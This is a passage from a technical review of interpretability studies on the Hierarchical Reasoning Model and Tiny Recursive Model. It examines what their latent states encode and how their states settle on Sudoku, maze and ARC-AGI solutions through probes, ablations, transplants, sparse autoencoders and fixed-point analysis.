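The participation ratio (PR) equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. In the trained HRM, PR was 89.95 for z_H and 30.22 for z_L. In an untrained copy, it was 40.75 for z_H and 42.09 for z_L, so the difference comes from training. PR for z_H also grew as the number of puzzles increased, while PR for z_L stayed about the same.

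Wang and colleagues relate this to the mouse cortex, where areas associated with more complex functions also have higher participation ratios. The result fits a flexible planner, but z_H could also simply be storing the answer. Each additional puzzle has a different solution, so z_H would have to vary in more ways to hold them all. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

### The answer and the scratchpad

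Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, proposed this simpler interpretation together with the Tiny Recursive Model. TRM replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network f, which has two jobs:

z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_L + z_H)

The network can distinguish updates to z_L from updates to z_H because only the z_L updates take the puzzle x as input. TRM updates z_L six times for each update of z_H, and three such cycles make a segment. As in HRM, training applies a loss to the answer after every segment, but TRM backpropagates through the whole last cycle, whereas HRM backpropagates through only the last two updates. With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus.

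Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that z_H is just the current answer in embedded form and that z_L is the working memory, which she compares to a chain of thought. The model needs z_H to store its current answer and z_L to store how it got there. This nearly reverses the roles the names suggest, since the reasoning happens in the "low-level" state and the "high-level" state holds its result.

Her evidence comes from one Sudoku. She passed each state through the output layer and took the most probable symbol in every cell. The table shows the bottom-right 3×3 box, with dots for cells that the puzzle leaves empty.

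| Row of the box | Puzzle | Solution | Decoded from z_H | Decoded from z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | · · 4 | 6 2 4 | 6 2 4 | 6 6 4 |
| Middle | · 1 · | 3 1 8 | 3 1 8 | 3 6 6 |
| Bottom | · 5 7 | 9 5 7 | 9 5 7 | 6 6 4 |

The puzzle gives only the 4 in the top row of the box. The output layer reads the missing 6 and 2 correctly from z_H, but reads both as 6 from z_L. In the middle row, it correctly reads 3, 1 and 8 from z_H, but reads 3, 6 and 6 from z_L, even though the puzzle gives the 1. In the bottom row, the z_L reading gets all three cells wrong, including the given 5 and 7. A Sudoku box must contain each digit once, but the z_L reading has six 6s and two 4s.

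The rest of the grid looks similar. The seventh row, for example, begins with 8 7 3 1 5 in the solution and in z_H, but with 3 3 3 6 5 in z_L. Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that z_L does not decode to a sensible output until f has turned it into z_H.

This is right as a description of the whole grid, but the reading of z_L is not random. Of the 63 cells counted, 24 match the solution, whereas arbitrary digits would match in about 7. The puzzle left 23 of those 24 cells empty, so the model had to work them out. z_L therefore seems to contain some of the answer in a form that the output layer can read. One possible reason is that the model adds z_L and z_H before each update, which may push them towards a partly shared coordinate system. One puzzle is too little to settle this, but it is safer to say that z_L does not decode to a valid solution than to say that it does not contain the solution.

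Another limitation of the example is that the grid decoded from z_H is already correct, so the model had solved the puzzle by then. A plan for reaching the answer would be hard to tell apart from the answer itself at that point. It would be more useful to compare the two states while the draft still contained errors.

### What would make a draft a plan

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* why z_H is so easy to read. The loss applies directly to the answer decoded from z_H, so training pushes z_H to represent a solution. The loss affects z_L only through z_H, so z_L can take any form that helps. This training should produce a readable draft after every segment, whether or not the model plans.

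The Sokoban result was more surprising because training never required that agent to display its route, whereas HRM is trained to produce the output that researchers then decode. In the maze task, HRM draws a route as its final output and doesn't walk through the maze. Its draft is therefore a draft of the answer rather than a plan for later actions, though the two are especially easy to confuse here because the answer is itself a route.

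Under a loose definition, any draft is a plan, because it usually predicts much of the final answer. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) decoded HRM and TRM after their first step and found recognisable parts of the solution in all three kinds of puzzle. They treat these decoded outputs as observations, not as evidence of a mechanism. They also call it a hypothesis that z_H corresponds to global planning. In their perturbation tests, high-level updates mostly affected nearby cells.

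A subgoal would have to be more specific than a draft, such as the box the model will complete next or a digit it has provisionally placed in a cell. One could look for it by training a probe on the state to predict which cells will change in the next segment. The baseline would be the same probe given only the decoded draft and its probabilities. Cells the model is unsure about are likely to change anyway, so only an improvement over this baseline would suggest that the state contains a plan beyond the draft. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jolicoeur-Martineau makes this comparison.

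Asadulaev and colleagues describe what happens between two drafts without using the idea of a plan. They decode z_H before and after an update and give each possible symbol a a score:

score(a) = log p_after(a) − log p_before(a)

If the probability of a 7 in some cell rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the 7 gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. They then show that, in a mixture of the two predictions, giving more weight to the later one reduces the error exactly when the correct symbol's score is above the average score, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. On this account, each update is an attempt to improve the current answer. This is compatible with a plan in z_L but doesn't require one.

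They also use it to change the training. Each segment's target is a corrupted copy of the finished solution, with less corruption from one segment to the next. A model with 0.8 million parameters trained this way reached 24% on ARC-AGI-1. Its intermediate answers are real subgoals, because training sets them as targets. But the researchers chose those subgoals in advance, so decoding them mainly shows whether the training worked.

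If HRM or TRM has a plan beyond its draft, z_L is the more natural place to look, since training does not directly constrain it. The output layer would then be the wrong tool for finding the plan. What each state holds may also depend on the puzzle. In interventions on HRM, Rodrigues and Kang found that z_L carries the intermediate route in the maze, while z_H carries the evolving solution in Sudoku.

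### Whether there is a separate planner to read

HRM's performance does not seem to come from the split between its two modules, which makes the planner interpretation less convincing. Ge and colleagues removed the high-level module and enlarged the low-level one from four layers to eight. The new model did about as well as the original on Sudoku and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved a slightly larger share of Sudokus than HRM.

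*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported similar results. An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted for HRM with everything else unchanged, scored within about 5 points of it. HRM's greater use of computation may partly explain the difference. Repeating the segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

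Most of that benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The model trained with more segments therefore can't be doing all of its reasoning in the later ones.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments suggest the opposite, at least for two states. When TRM carried only one state forward, its accuracy on the hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, which she attributes to the lack of a separate place for the answer. Splitting z_L into six states lowered accuracy to 77.6%, and using separate networks for the two jobs lowered it to 82.4%. TRM therefore seems to benefit from having two states but not from having a specialised module for each.

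Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Their model has one state s, whose 512 channels change at different speeds:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·f(s + x)

The formula leaves out a rescaling of s. Each channel has its own fixed rate a. A channel with a = 1 keeps only the latest output of the network, while the slowest, with a = 1/49, averages over many updates. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels. The table gives accuracy on the hard Sudokus at the end of training.

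| Model | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| TRM, retrained for comparison | 77.3 |
| One state, no averaging | 55.0 |
| One state, the same rate for all channels | 81.9 |
| One state, many rates, answer read from all channels | 86.9 |
| One state, many rates, answer read from the slower half | 91.2 |

TRM reached 88.3% at its best point before it began to overfit, so the gap between the best versions of the two models is smaller than in the table. The most informative row is the single state without averaging. It reached 99.3% on its training puzzles, so it had room for both the reasoning and the answer, but it memorised those puzzles and failed on new ones.

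Glass and colleagues therefore suggest that TRM's separate answer state helps mainly because it changes slowly and limits what can reach the output, which makes memorising harder. They still describe the fast channels as working memory and the slow ones as where the answer forms. This keeps Jolicoeur-Martineau's division between reasoning and answer, but puts both in one vector, with no module that plans for another.

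These comparisons are about what a model needs to perform well. They can't rule out that a trained HRM learned to use one of its two modules for planning, because one network may rely on a component that another could do without.

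## Probes, ablations and transplants in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Rodrigues and Kang applied most of the standard methods for studying hidden states to HRM. They used the released Sudoku and maze models, switched off early stopping, and numbered the 16 segments as steps 0 to 15. For the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, they used only probes and sparse autoencoders. Each ARC-AGI-2 task has its own rule, so it is unclear what a transplant from one task to another should do.

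The paper calls z_H a "dynamic plan" in one caption but mostly a solution state in the text. "Solution state" fits the experiments better, because they all score the grid that HRM produces rather than any plan for reaching it.

### Changing a whole state

Rodrigues and Kang set a state to zero, either at one step or at all 16. They also froze a state from some step onward, or replaced it with the corresponding state from an unrelated puzzle, called the donor. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points. The Sudoku score is the share of correct cells, normally about 80%. The maze score is the share of grids with a valid path from start to goal, normally about 93%.

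| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at step 12 only | −13.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Freeze from step 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Insert donor state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, zeroing either state at every step lowers HRM's accuracy to 62.5% of cells. A plain transformer that Rodrigues and Kang trained for comparison, which processes the puzzle only once, gets a similar 61.9%. HRM apparently needs both states to gain much from repeating its computation.

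Zeroing z_H for a single step reduces performance by 6.8 points at step 0 and 26.0 at step 15, while zeroing z_L never reduces it by more than 1.0 point at the steps tested. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the solution is concentrated in z_H. However, HRM updates z_L twice, using z_H and the puzzle, before it next updates z_H, so it can rebuild a missing z_L almost at once. The result shows that HRM can recover most of what z_L holds from elsewhere, but z_L may still hold much of the solution. The same problem of interpretation arose for the toy agent with two interchangeable coordinates.

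Zeroing also puts HRM in a state it never produces itself, because each module ends by rescaling its output vectors to a standard size. The results for z_L suggest that this matters. Freezing z_L from an early step has almost no effect, but zeroing it at every step lowers performance by 19.3 points. Either the frozen state still contains useful information about the puzzle, or the zeros themselves cause the drop. Replacing z_L with its average over many puzzles would help to separate these explanations.

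Zeroing z_H at step 15 alone does more harm than zeroing it at all 16 steps. The same is true on the maze, where the losses are 38.5 and 32.5 points respectively. If the damage came only from losing the contents of z_H, zeroing it at every step should be at least as harmful. Perhaps z_L adapts when z_H is missing from the start, whereas a late z_L works only with a nearly finished z_H. The loss at step 15 would then come partly from a mismatch between the two states.

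Freezing z_H after the first step lowers the score by 9.1 points, but freezing it at step 8 has almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because HRM reads its answer from z_H, so freezing z_H largely freezes the answer too. The freezing curve therefore mostly measures how good the draft answer already was at each step.

Rodrigues and Kang also moved z_H between steps of the same Sudoku. Putting the state from step 9, 12 or 15 into step 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Putting the state from step 10 into steps 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They take this asymmetry to confirm "monotonic refinement", in which each state improves on the one before.

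These effects are in the expected direction but small. Even a head start of 13 steps adds only 0.6 points, probably because HRM has enough steps to finish the easier puzzles anyway and a later state doesn't help with the ones it fails. Averages over 1,000 puzzles also can't show that the answer to any single puzzle improves steadily. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's answer does not improve uniformly and that one critical step makes it correct.

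### Transplants between puzzles

The strongest evidence about z_H in Sudoku comes from replacing it with z_H from another puzzle. Over 250 pairs of puzzles, HRM normally got 78.3% of cells right, but it got 11.6% when z_H was replaced at step 15. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11.1% of cells, so HRM's output after the replacement matched the correct solution hardly better than a random solution would.

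At step 15 this is almost guaranteed, because the transplant puts the donor's nearly finished answer into the state from which HRM is about to produce its own. The result at step 4 is more informative, because HRM still had 11 segments left and received the correct puzzle as input at every low-level update. Even so, it ended with only 17.7% of cells right and overwrote some of the digits given in the puzzle. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped enforcing a worse one.

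Rodrigues and Kang report that the output moves towards the donor puzzle's constraints, and they show one grid in which this happens. Their table measures how far the output departs from the target's solution, but not how well it matches the donor's. Measuring the match with the donor would test the transplant better, because random damage could also move the output away from the target's solution. Still, zeroing z_H at any step leaves more than half of the cells correct, so the much larger loss from the transplant must come from what the donor state contains or from how far it conflicts with the rest of the computation.

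The transplants show that HRM uses z_H in Sudoku. They don't show that z_H contains a plan in addition to the draft, since an embedded copy of the donor's draft would have the same effect.

### Why the maze gives a different result

HRM solves most mazes very early. The share of its grids that contain a valid path rises from 24.7% at step 0 to 88.7% at step 1, then levels off near 93%. Few mazes are left for later steps to solve, which explains why freezing either state has little effect.

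The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the score. A maze has 900 cells, most of which HRM only has to copy from the input. Zeroing z_H at every step lowers the share of correct cells by 0.8 percentage points but the share of valid paths by 32.5, because one wrong cell can break a path.

In the donor experiment, the two states swap roles. Inserting another maze's z_L lowers the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward. Inserting another maze's z_H has little effect until step 15, when it lowers the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the intermediate route and that z_H becomes important when HRM produces the output.

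The zeroing results make this harder to accept as it stands. If HRM stores the route in z_L, zeroing z_L should hurt performance, but doing so at a single step never lowers it by more than 4.5 points. z_H may hold a second copy of the route, or HRM may not need a stored copy because it can compute most of the route from the maze itself within a segment or two.

The donor results show which state prevails when z_H and z_L conflict. In the maze, a wrong z_L spoils a correct z_H, while a wrong z_H disappears as HRM recomputes it from z_L. In Sudoku, the roles of z_L and z_H are reversed. The weaker state may still contain information.

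A broken path also doesn't show that HRM drew the donor's route, because both the donor's route and a meaningless one would run into walls in the new maze. It would be useful to compare the result with an equally large random disturbance of z_L, and to count how many output cells lie on the donor's route.

Rodrigues and Kang tested only one trained model per task, so it is also unclear whether the difference comes from the puzzles. A second maze model, trained from a different starting point, might divide the work differently.

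### Probe scores without a baseline

The probes targeted properties of the puzzle and properties of HRM's current draft. A linear probe reads the puzzle properties, such as where the walls are, almost perfectly from the first step because they come straight from the input. In Sudoku, the draft properties include whether a digit is correct and whether it appears twice in its row, column or box. In the maze, they include whether the drawn path is valid and whether the whole grid matches the solution.

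Rodrigues and Kang give no majority-class rates, but HRM's accuracy gives estimates for some of them. A probe that always answers "correct" would be right for about 82% of the Sudoku cells. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) lists HRM's score on complete mazes as 74.5%, so a probe that always answers "solved" would be right about that often. The table compares these estimates with probe accuracy at step 15, in percent.

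| Target | Probe on z_H | Probe on z_L | Estimated majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit repeated in row | 88.3 | 88.2 | unknown |
| Digit repeated in column | 87.8 | 87.6 | unknown |
| Digit repeated in box | 87.5 | 87.1 | unknown |
| Digit correct | 82.5 | 83.3 | 78 to 82 |
| Maze path valid | 95.7 | 92.1 | 92 to 94 |
| Maze solved exactly | 77.5 | 75.8 | about 75 |

The estimates come from slightly different sets of puzzles, so differences of a point or two mean little, but most of these accuracies are far less impressive when compared with the estimates. The probe for a correct digit may do no better than a constant guess. The probe for a valid path does about 3 points better than a constant guess on z_H, a difference of 6 of the 200 test mazes, and no better on z_L. The evidence that z_L encodes path validity in a linear form is therefore very weak.

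We can't tell whether the 88% accuracy on rule violations is well above the majority rate or only slightly above it. A solved Sudoku contains no repeated digits, and HRM solves about half of the puzzles, so "not repeated" must be by far the more common label.

The rise in accuracy over the steps has a similar problem, because most of it reflects HRM drawing more valid paths. The valid-path probe on z_H improves from 84.6% at step 0 to 95.7% at step 15, which Rodrigues and Kang describe as information becoming more accessible. Over the same steps, the share of valid paths rises from about 25% to about 93%. Always guessing the more common label would therefore be right about 75% of the time at step 0 and 93% at step 15, and the probe removes about 40% of that guess's errors at both steps.

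One linear probe scores clearly above any plausible baseline. It identifies the digit in a cell from z_L with 63.6% accuracy at step 0 and 90.9% at step 15. Rodrigues and Kang group this label with the unchanging features of the input, but they define it as the digit currently in the cell, and the rise in accuracy suggests that the label changes with the model's draft solution. If so, z_L contains most of the current grid, and the redundancy that could hide the effect of an ablation has been measured in HRM.

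They also trained nonlinear probes with two hidden layers. On Sudoku, these beat the linear probes by less than a point on average. On the maze, they report gains of up to 17.4 points for z_L at step 15, mainly in predicting whether the path connects start and goal. This can't be correct as reported, since the linear probe already scores 92.3% on that target and adding 17.4 points would exceed 100%. The two figures presumably come from different set-ups.

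### Removing a probe's direction

Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probe directions from the states by projection and let HRM continue. In both Sudoku and the maze, the effect was close to zero and similar to that of removing random directions. They conclude that these directions "do not display any causal relevance", and more generally that a model does not necessarily use a feature that can be read from its states.

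The general principle is sound, and the experiments on BERT and Gemma support it well. HRM is a weaker example because its null result could have several causes.

The most obvious explanation comes from the baselines. If a probe barely beats a constant guess, its direction may contain almost no information about the target, and removing that direction should have no effect. The probe would then have failed to decode the target, which is different from HRM ignoring decodable information. This could apply to the correctness probe and to the maze probes on z_L, but probably not to every target.

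Another possibility is that the information remains after the removal. The intervention removes one of the 512 dimensions that each state has per cell, whereas Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 directions to erase coarse part-of-speech information from BERT. Rodrigues and Kang do not report whether a new probe could still find the target afterward.

The reported measurements suggest that the information often could still be read from the hidden state after one probe's direction is removed. Each probe was trained with five random seeds, and the resulting directions were compared by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Two probes for the same Sudoku target had an average cosine of about 0.71, so removing one probe's direction leaves about half the squared length of the other's (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5). The overlap on z_H was far lower for several maze targets.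 Probes that detect dead ends had a cosine of 0.02, so removing one direction leaves the other almost unchanged.

The directions for row, column and box violations were nearly the same, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with one another. A linear probe apparently finds one general signal that something is wrong with a cell, and little information about which rule the cell breaks. The correctness direction points partly the opposite way, with cosines between −0.33 and −0.50.

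Steering, which worked in the Sokoban agent, would be another test. Researchers could push a correct cell's hidden state towards "repeated in row" and see whether HRM revises the cell in the next segment. A clear effect would show that HRM can respond to the signal, even if removing the signal does no harm. The test would also bear more directly on whether HRM plans than any of the existing probe targets, because it looks for a later correction, while they describe only the current draft.

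### Sparse features and a missing control

Rodrigues and Kang also trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2,048 features. During an intervention, they encoded HRM's state, set either the 50 strongest features or 50 random ones to zero, decoded the result back into a state, and let HRM continue. All values are changes in percentage points.

| Task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
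| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences between top and random features is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that SAE features matter more to HRM than probe directions do, because removing the features has a larger effect. They also conclude that HRM's computation is distributed over the state instead of depending on a small set of features.

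Both conclusions need an unreported control in which the state is encoded and decoded without removing any features. An SAE never rebuilds a state perfectly, and the procedure replaces the original state with the imperfect copy. If the copy alone lowers the Sudoku score by about 3.4 points, top and random features will appear equally important even if removing either set changes nothing. Subtracting the chosen features from the original state, as in the Gemma experiment, avoids this problem.

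Of the dictionary's 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If Rodrigues and Kang drew the random features from the whole dictionary, about 44 of the 50 would almost always be zero already. Removing the other six seems unlikely to do as much damage as removing the 50 strongest. The imperfect copy is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain why both interventions improve ARC-AGI-2 by the same amount.

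In language models, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be essential. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B and reports that removing the SAE's errors in the residual stream completely destroyed the model's performance.

The results are inconsistent across different numbers of removed features. Removing the top 16 features lowers performance by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for a random 16, a highly significant difference. With 32 features, the loss is about 12 points for both sets. With 50, it is only about 3.5 points, even though the top 50 include the top 32, so something other than the number of features must have differed between these runs. The 16-feature result is at least a hint that some features matter more than others.

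The ranking may also have missed the features that most affect behaviour, since the Gemma experiment showed that these need not be the strongest. Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that strength may be the wrong criterion and suggest ranking features by their estimated effect on the output.

They also looked for features that stand for a single concept. A feature counted if its correlation with one label was more than twice its correlation with any other, and none met this criterion. The criterion is strict for labels that overlap so heavily, because a good detector of rule violations would correlate with all three violation labels and fail. The feature most specific to box violations had a correlation of 0.41 with that label, and its next-highest correlation, with another label, was 0.40.

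The distributed picture could be a side effect of HRM's training, which sends the error signal through only the last update of each state. To test this, Rodrigues and Kang trained two new Sudoku models with the same data and random seed. One used the standard method, and the other sent the error signal through all the updates within a segment. They then repeated the SAE experiment on 200 puzzles.

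| Training | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Full backpropagation within a segment | −29.64 | −29.63 |

Rodrigues and Kang infer that full backpropagation makes the SAE features matter much more but does not concentrate their importance in the top ones. The missing control affects this result even more. The 200 puzzles have 16,200 cells, so a gap of 0.01 points is one or two cells. We would expect a gap this small if nearly all of the damage came from the SAE's imperfect copy of the hidden states, either because the SAE copied the new model's states poorly or because that model is less tolerant of small errors.

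The check also covers only part of the training question, because even in the second model no error signal passes from one segment back to an earlier one. Directly training a plan that spans several segments would require that signal.

### How far a change in one cell spreads

The names of the two states suggest that z_H surveys the whole puzzle while z_L works out details. Miyanishi and Morimura turned this into something measurable. They disturbed the state at one cell with random noise, let the model continue, and recorded how much the state changed at every cell. If A(u) is the size of the change at cell u, the locality score of the disturbed cell v is

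L(v) = (sum of A(u) over the neighbourhood of v) / (sum of A(u) over all cells)

A score of 1 means that the whole effect stays in the neighbourhood. In Sudoku, the neighbourhood is the 3×3 box that contains the cell. In the maze, it is the cell and the cells next to it on the path. In ARC-AGI, it is the connected object of one colour. The baseline is the share of the effect that would fall inside the neighbourhood if the effect spread evenly, which is 9/81 = 0.111 for a Sudoku box.

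Miyanishi and Morimura measured both HRM and TRM, disturbing 30 to 50 examples per task. The table gives the scores for disturbing z_H and measuring it within the same cycle.

| Model | Task | Locality of z_H | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Maze | 0.373 | 0.026 | 14.3 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 0.374 | 0.111 | 3.4 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 0.619 | 0.384 | 1.6 |
| TRM | Maze | 0.580 | 0.026 | 22.3 |
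| TRM | Sudoku | 0.193 | 0.111 | 1.7 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 0.754 | 0.314 | 2.4 |

If z_H were a global planner, a change at one cell should quickly affect the whole grid. But Miyanishi and Morimura found that a disproportionate share of the effect stays nearby in all six cases, and that z_H is at least as local as z_L in each. The gap between the two states varies greatly, and is negligible for HRM on Sudoku, where z_H scores 0.374 and z_L 0.371. For TRM on the maze, z_H scores 0.580 and z_L only 0.032, so there the supposedly low-level state spreads changes across the route.

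A change to z_H begins in one place and spreads to the rest of the puzzle through repeated updates. When Miyanishi and Morimura disturbed TRM's z_H and measured it one cycle later, the maze score fell from 0.580 to 0.039, close to the baseline, and the ARC-AGI score fell from 0.754 to 0.434. Whether z_H looks local or global therefore depends on when it is measured.

This fits the view that z_H is a draft of the answer. Changing one cell of a draft affects that cell first, and other cells change only when the model computes the consequences. The view also fits Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku transplants, where z_H behaved like a stored solution.

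The neighbourhood used to define "local" includes the disturbed cell itself, so a state that keeps most of its old value would score well without any exchange between neighbours. In a separate analysis of Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell and tested whether the effect favours the same box, row or column. The effect was spread almost evenly. If the same holds for the scores in the table, about 30% of the change in HRM stays in the disturbed cell and the rest is spread over the grid with no preference for the box.

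The comparison between the two states also depends on the method. Miyanishi and Morimura used derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, to measure the share of influence that stays in the same cell. By this measure, HRM's low-level output is more local than its high-level output in the maze (0.331 against 0.225) and in Sudoku (0.289 against 0.205), while the two are nearly equal on ARC-AGI. The maze and Sudoku results fit the original account of the two levels better.

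Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise experiment because it shows the effect of a change of realistic size. That is reasonable, but they had to choose the size of the noise and check each case for disturbances too weak or too strong to interpret. Their results count against the assumption that z_H acts on the whole puzzle at once, but don't establish that z_H is generally more local than z_L.

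## How the states of recursive puzzle solvers move towards a solution

Rodrigues and Kang use averages over many puzzles to support their claim that HRM refines its answer steadily. Other researchers have followed the state through one puzzle at a time.

### Following one state through a puzzle

HRM and TRM apply the same weights in every segment. Each segment takes the whole state s (z_H and z_L together) and the puzzle x, and computes a new state F(s, x). Since x stays the same, a run is a path through the space of possible states. In a TRM for Sudoku, this space has 99,328 dimensions.

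Researchers draw such a path with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the saved states vary most, and plot the states along the first two. The plot shows whether a run jumps, circles or stays in one region. It leaves out movement in all other directions, so a run that looks still may be moving in those. Researchers who know the solution can also compute the loss after each segment, as in training.

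A state s* is a fixed point if F(s*, x) = s*. A model that reaches one gives the same answer from then on. If nearby states move towards the fixed point, it is an attractor. If they move towards it along some directions and away from it along others, it is a saddle point, and a run can spend a long time near it before leaving.

The Jacobian J describes what happens close to a state. It is a matrix that lists how much each number in the next state changes when each number in the current state changes slightly. For a small displacement δ,

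F(s + δ, x) ≈ F(s, x) + Jδ

The gain in the direction of δ is the length of Jδ divided by the length of δ. A gain of 0.5 halves a small displacement over one segment, and a gain of 2 doubles it. The gain can be below 1 in one direction and above 1 in another at the same state.

### Sudden solutions behind a smooth average

Ren and Liu found that HRM's loss, averaged over all their test Sudokus, falls smoothly with each segment. On single puzzles, however, the loss drops quickly to a fairly low value and stays there for many segments. It then either falls to almost zero within a few segments or never gets that low.

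Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves 16 puzzles, one per segment, and solves each all at once. The average error then falls by one sixteenth per segment, although no single answer improves gradually. In this example, the average error depends only on how many puzzles the model has solved so far.

Ren and Liu sorted the paths by eye into four types, using two-dimensional plots.

| Type | Path of the state | Final answer |
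|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments and stays | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps away | Correct |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates without settling | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

TRM behaves similarly on a set of pencil puzzles that includes Sudoku. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* describes quick successes, delayed successes with a sudden escape, and failures in which the state oscillates in a bounded region.

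The long plateau occurs mainly in hard Sudokus, because HRM solves most mazes almost at once. On ARC-AGI, Miyanishi and Morimura found no single sharp change in the states of HRM or TRM.

### False fixed points and a count of conflicts

In a non-trivial failure, HRM settles on a state that decodes to a wrong grid. Ren and Liu call this a spurious, or false, fixed point. They examined one puzzle in which HRM lingered near such a point before finding the solution, and started the model from many other states in the same plane. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started closer to the true fixed point, but when it started closer to the false one, it stayed at the false one for a varying number of segments, sometimes for good. A fairly clear line separated the two groups of starting states.

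HRM has no access to the solution while it runs, so something other than correctness must make a wrong grid attractive. Ren and Liu suggest the number of rule violations. For every row, column and box u and every digit d, they count how often d occurs in u, and add up the surplus:

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

A grid has E = 0 exactly when it breaks no Sudoku rule. A wrong grid can be a local minimum of E. For example, swapping a 2 and a 7 in the same row and box of a solved grid leaves every digit once in that row and box, but one column now has two 7s and another has two 2s, so E = 2. If a solver corrects only the cell that should hold the 2, the row, the box and the second column each have two 2s, so E rises to 3. Correcting the other cell as well brings E to 0.

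No change to a single cell lowers E in this grid. Every row and box is complete, so any change creates one duplicate in a row and another in a box, and it can remove at most one duplicate from a column. A solver that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would be stuck.

Ren and Liu found a similar barrier in their example. Along the straight line from the false fixed point to the true one, E rises slightly and then drops to 0. They warn that it would be premature to say HRM minimises E. HRM can change many cells in one segment, so it could cross a barrier that stops a solver that changes one cell at a time. E also doesn't measure whether a grid matches the digits given in the puzzle, so a valid grid that contradicts them would still score 0.

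### Nearly solved puzzles and repeated attempts

The correct answer should also be a fixed point, where the state stops changing. Wang and colleagues relied on this assumption to justify sending HRM's training error signal through only the last updates. The assumption holds well on hard test Sudokus, where later segments do not alter the answer once HRM finds it.

Ren and Liu then removed only one row, or even one cell, from complete grids. HRM often solved these puzzles in the first segments and then changed the correct answer to a wrong one. It stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never solved a puzzle with a single missing cell.

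They attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training only on very hard ones, which gives it little training in finishing easy ones. They retrained it with an extra copy of each puzzle that had some of the missing digits filled in. This "data mixing" removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Two other changes give HRM more attempts at the same puzzle. One renames the digits, for example by swapping 1s and 4s, and reverses the renaming in the answer. The other runs ten versions of the model saved at different times in the second half of training. HRM has a halting output that scores whether to stop, and Ren and Liu take a majority vote among the runs it ended within the limit. The table gives the percentage of Sudokus solved.

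| Attempts | Original training | With data mixing |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Renamed digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Renaming the digits leaves the logic of a puzzle unchanged, and HRM had seen renamed puzzles in training, yet nine renamed copies raised its accuracy by 18.2 points. Whether HRM solves a puzzle therefore depends partly on which symbols stand for which digits. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing", meaning that it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, so more attempts give it more chances to reach the right one.

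In the maze, using the ten saved versions raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, but swapping start and goal raised it only to 76.7%. Ren and Liu attribute most maze failures to unstable solutions and a smaller share to false attractors. Some of these failures may be correct solutions marked wrong, since a maze can have several shortest paths and the dataset accepts only one. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* reports that TRM's maze score rises from 83.8% to 90.8% when any shortest path counts as correct.

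### Early commitment in TRM

In *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, an ICLR workshop paper, Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) found much the same in TRM on Sudoku. They trained a sparse autoencoder on TRM's states and report that the model forms a hypothesis about the solution early. The autoencoder's feature activations then settle into a nearly periodic pattern, which mostly stabilises the answer instead of improving it. Runs from different starting states separate within the first few steps and end in different local minima. Failed runs stay at a high loss and stop exploring.

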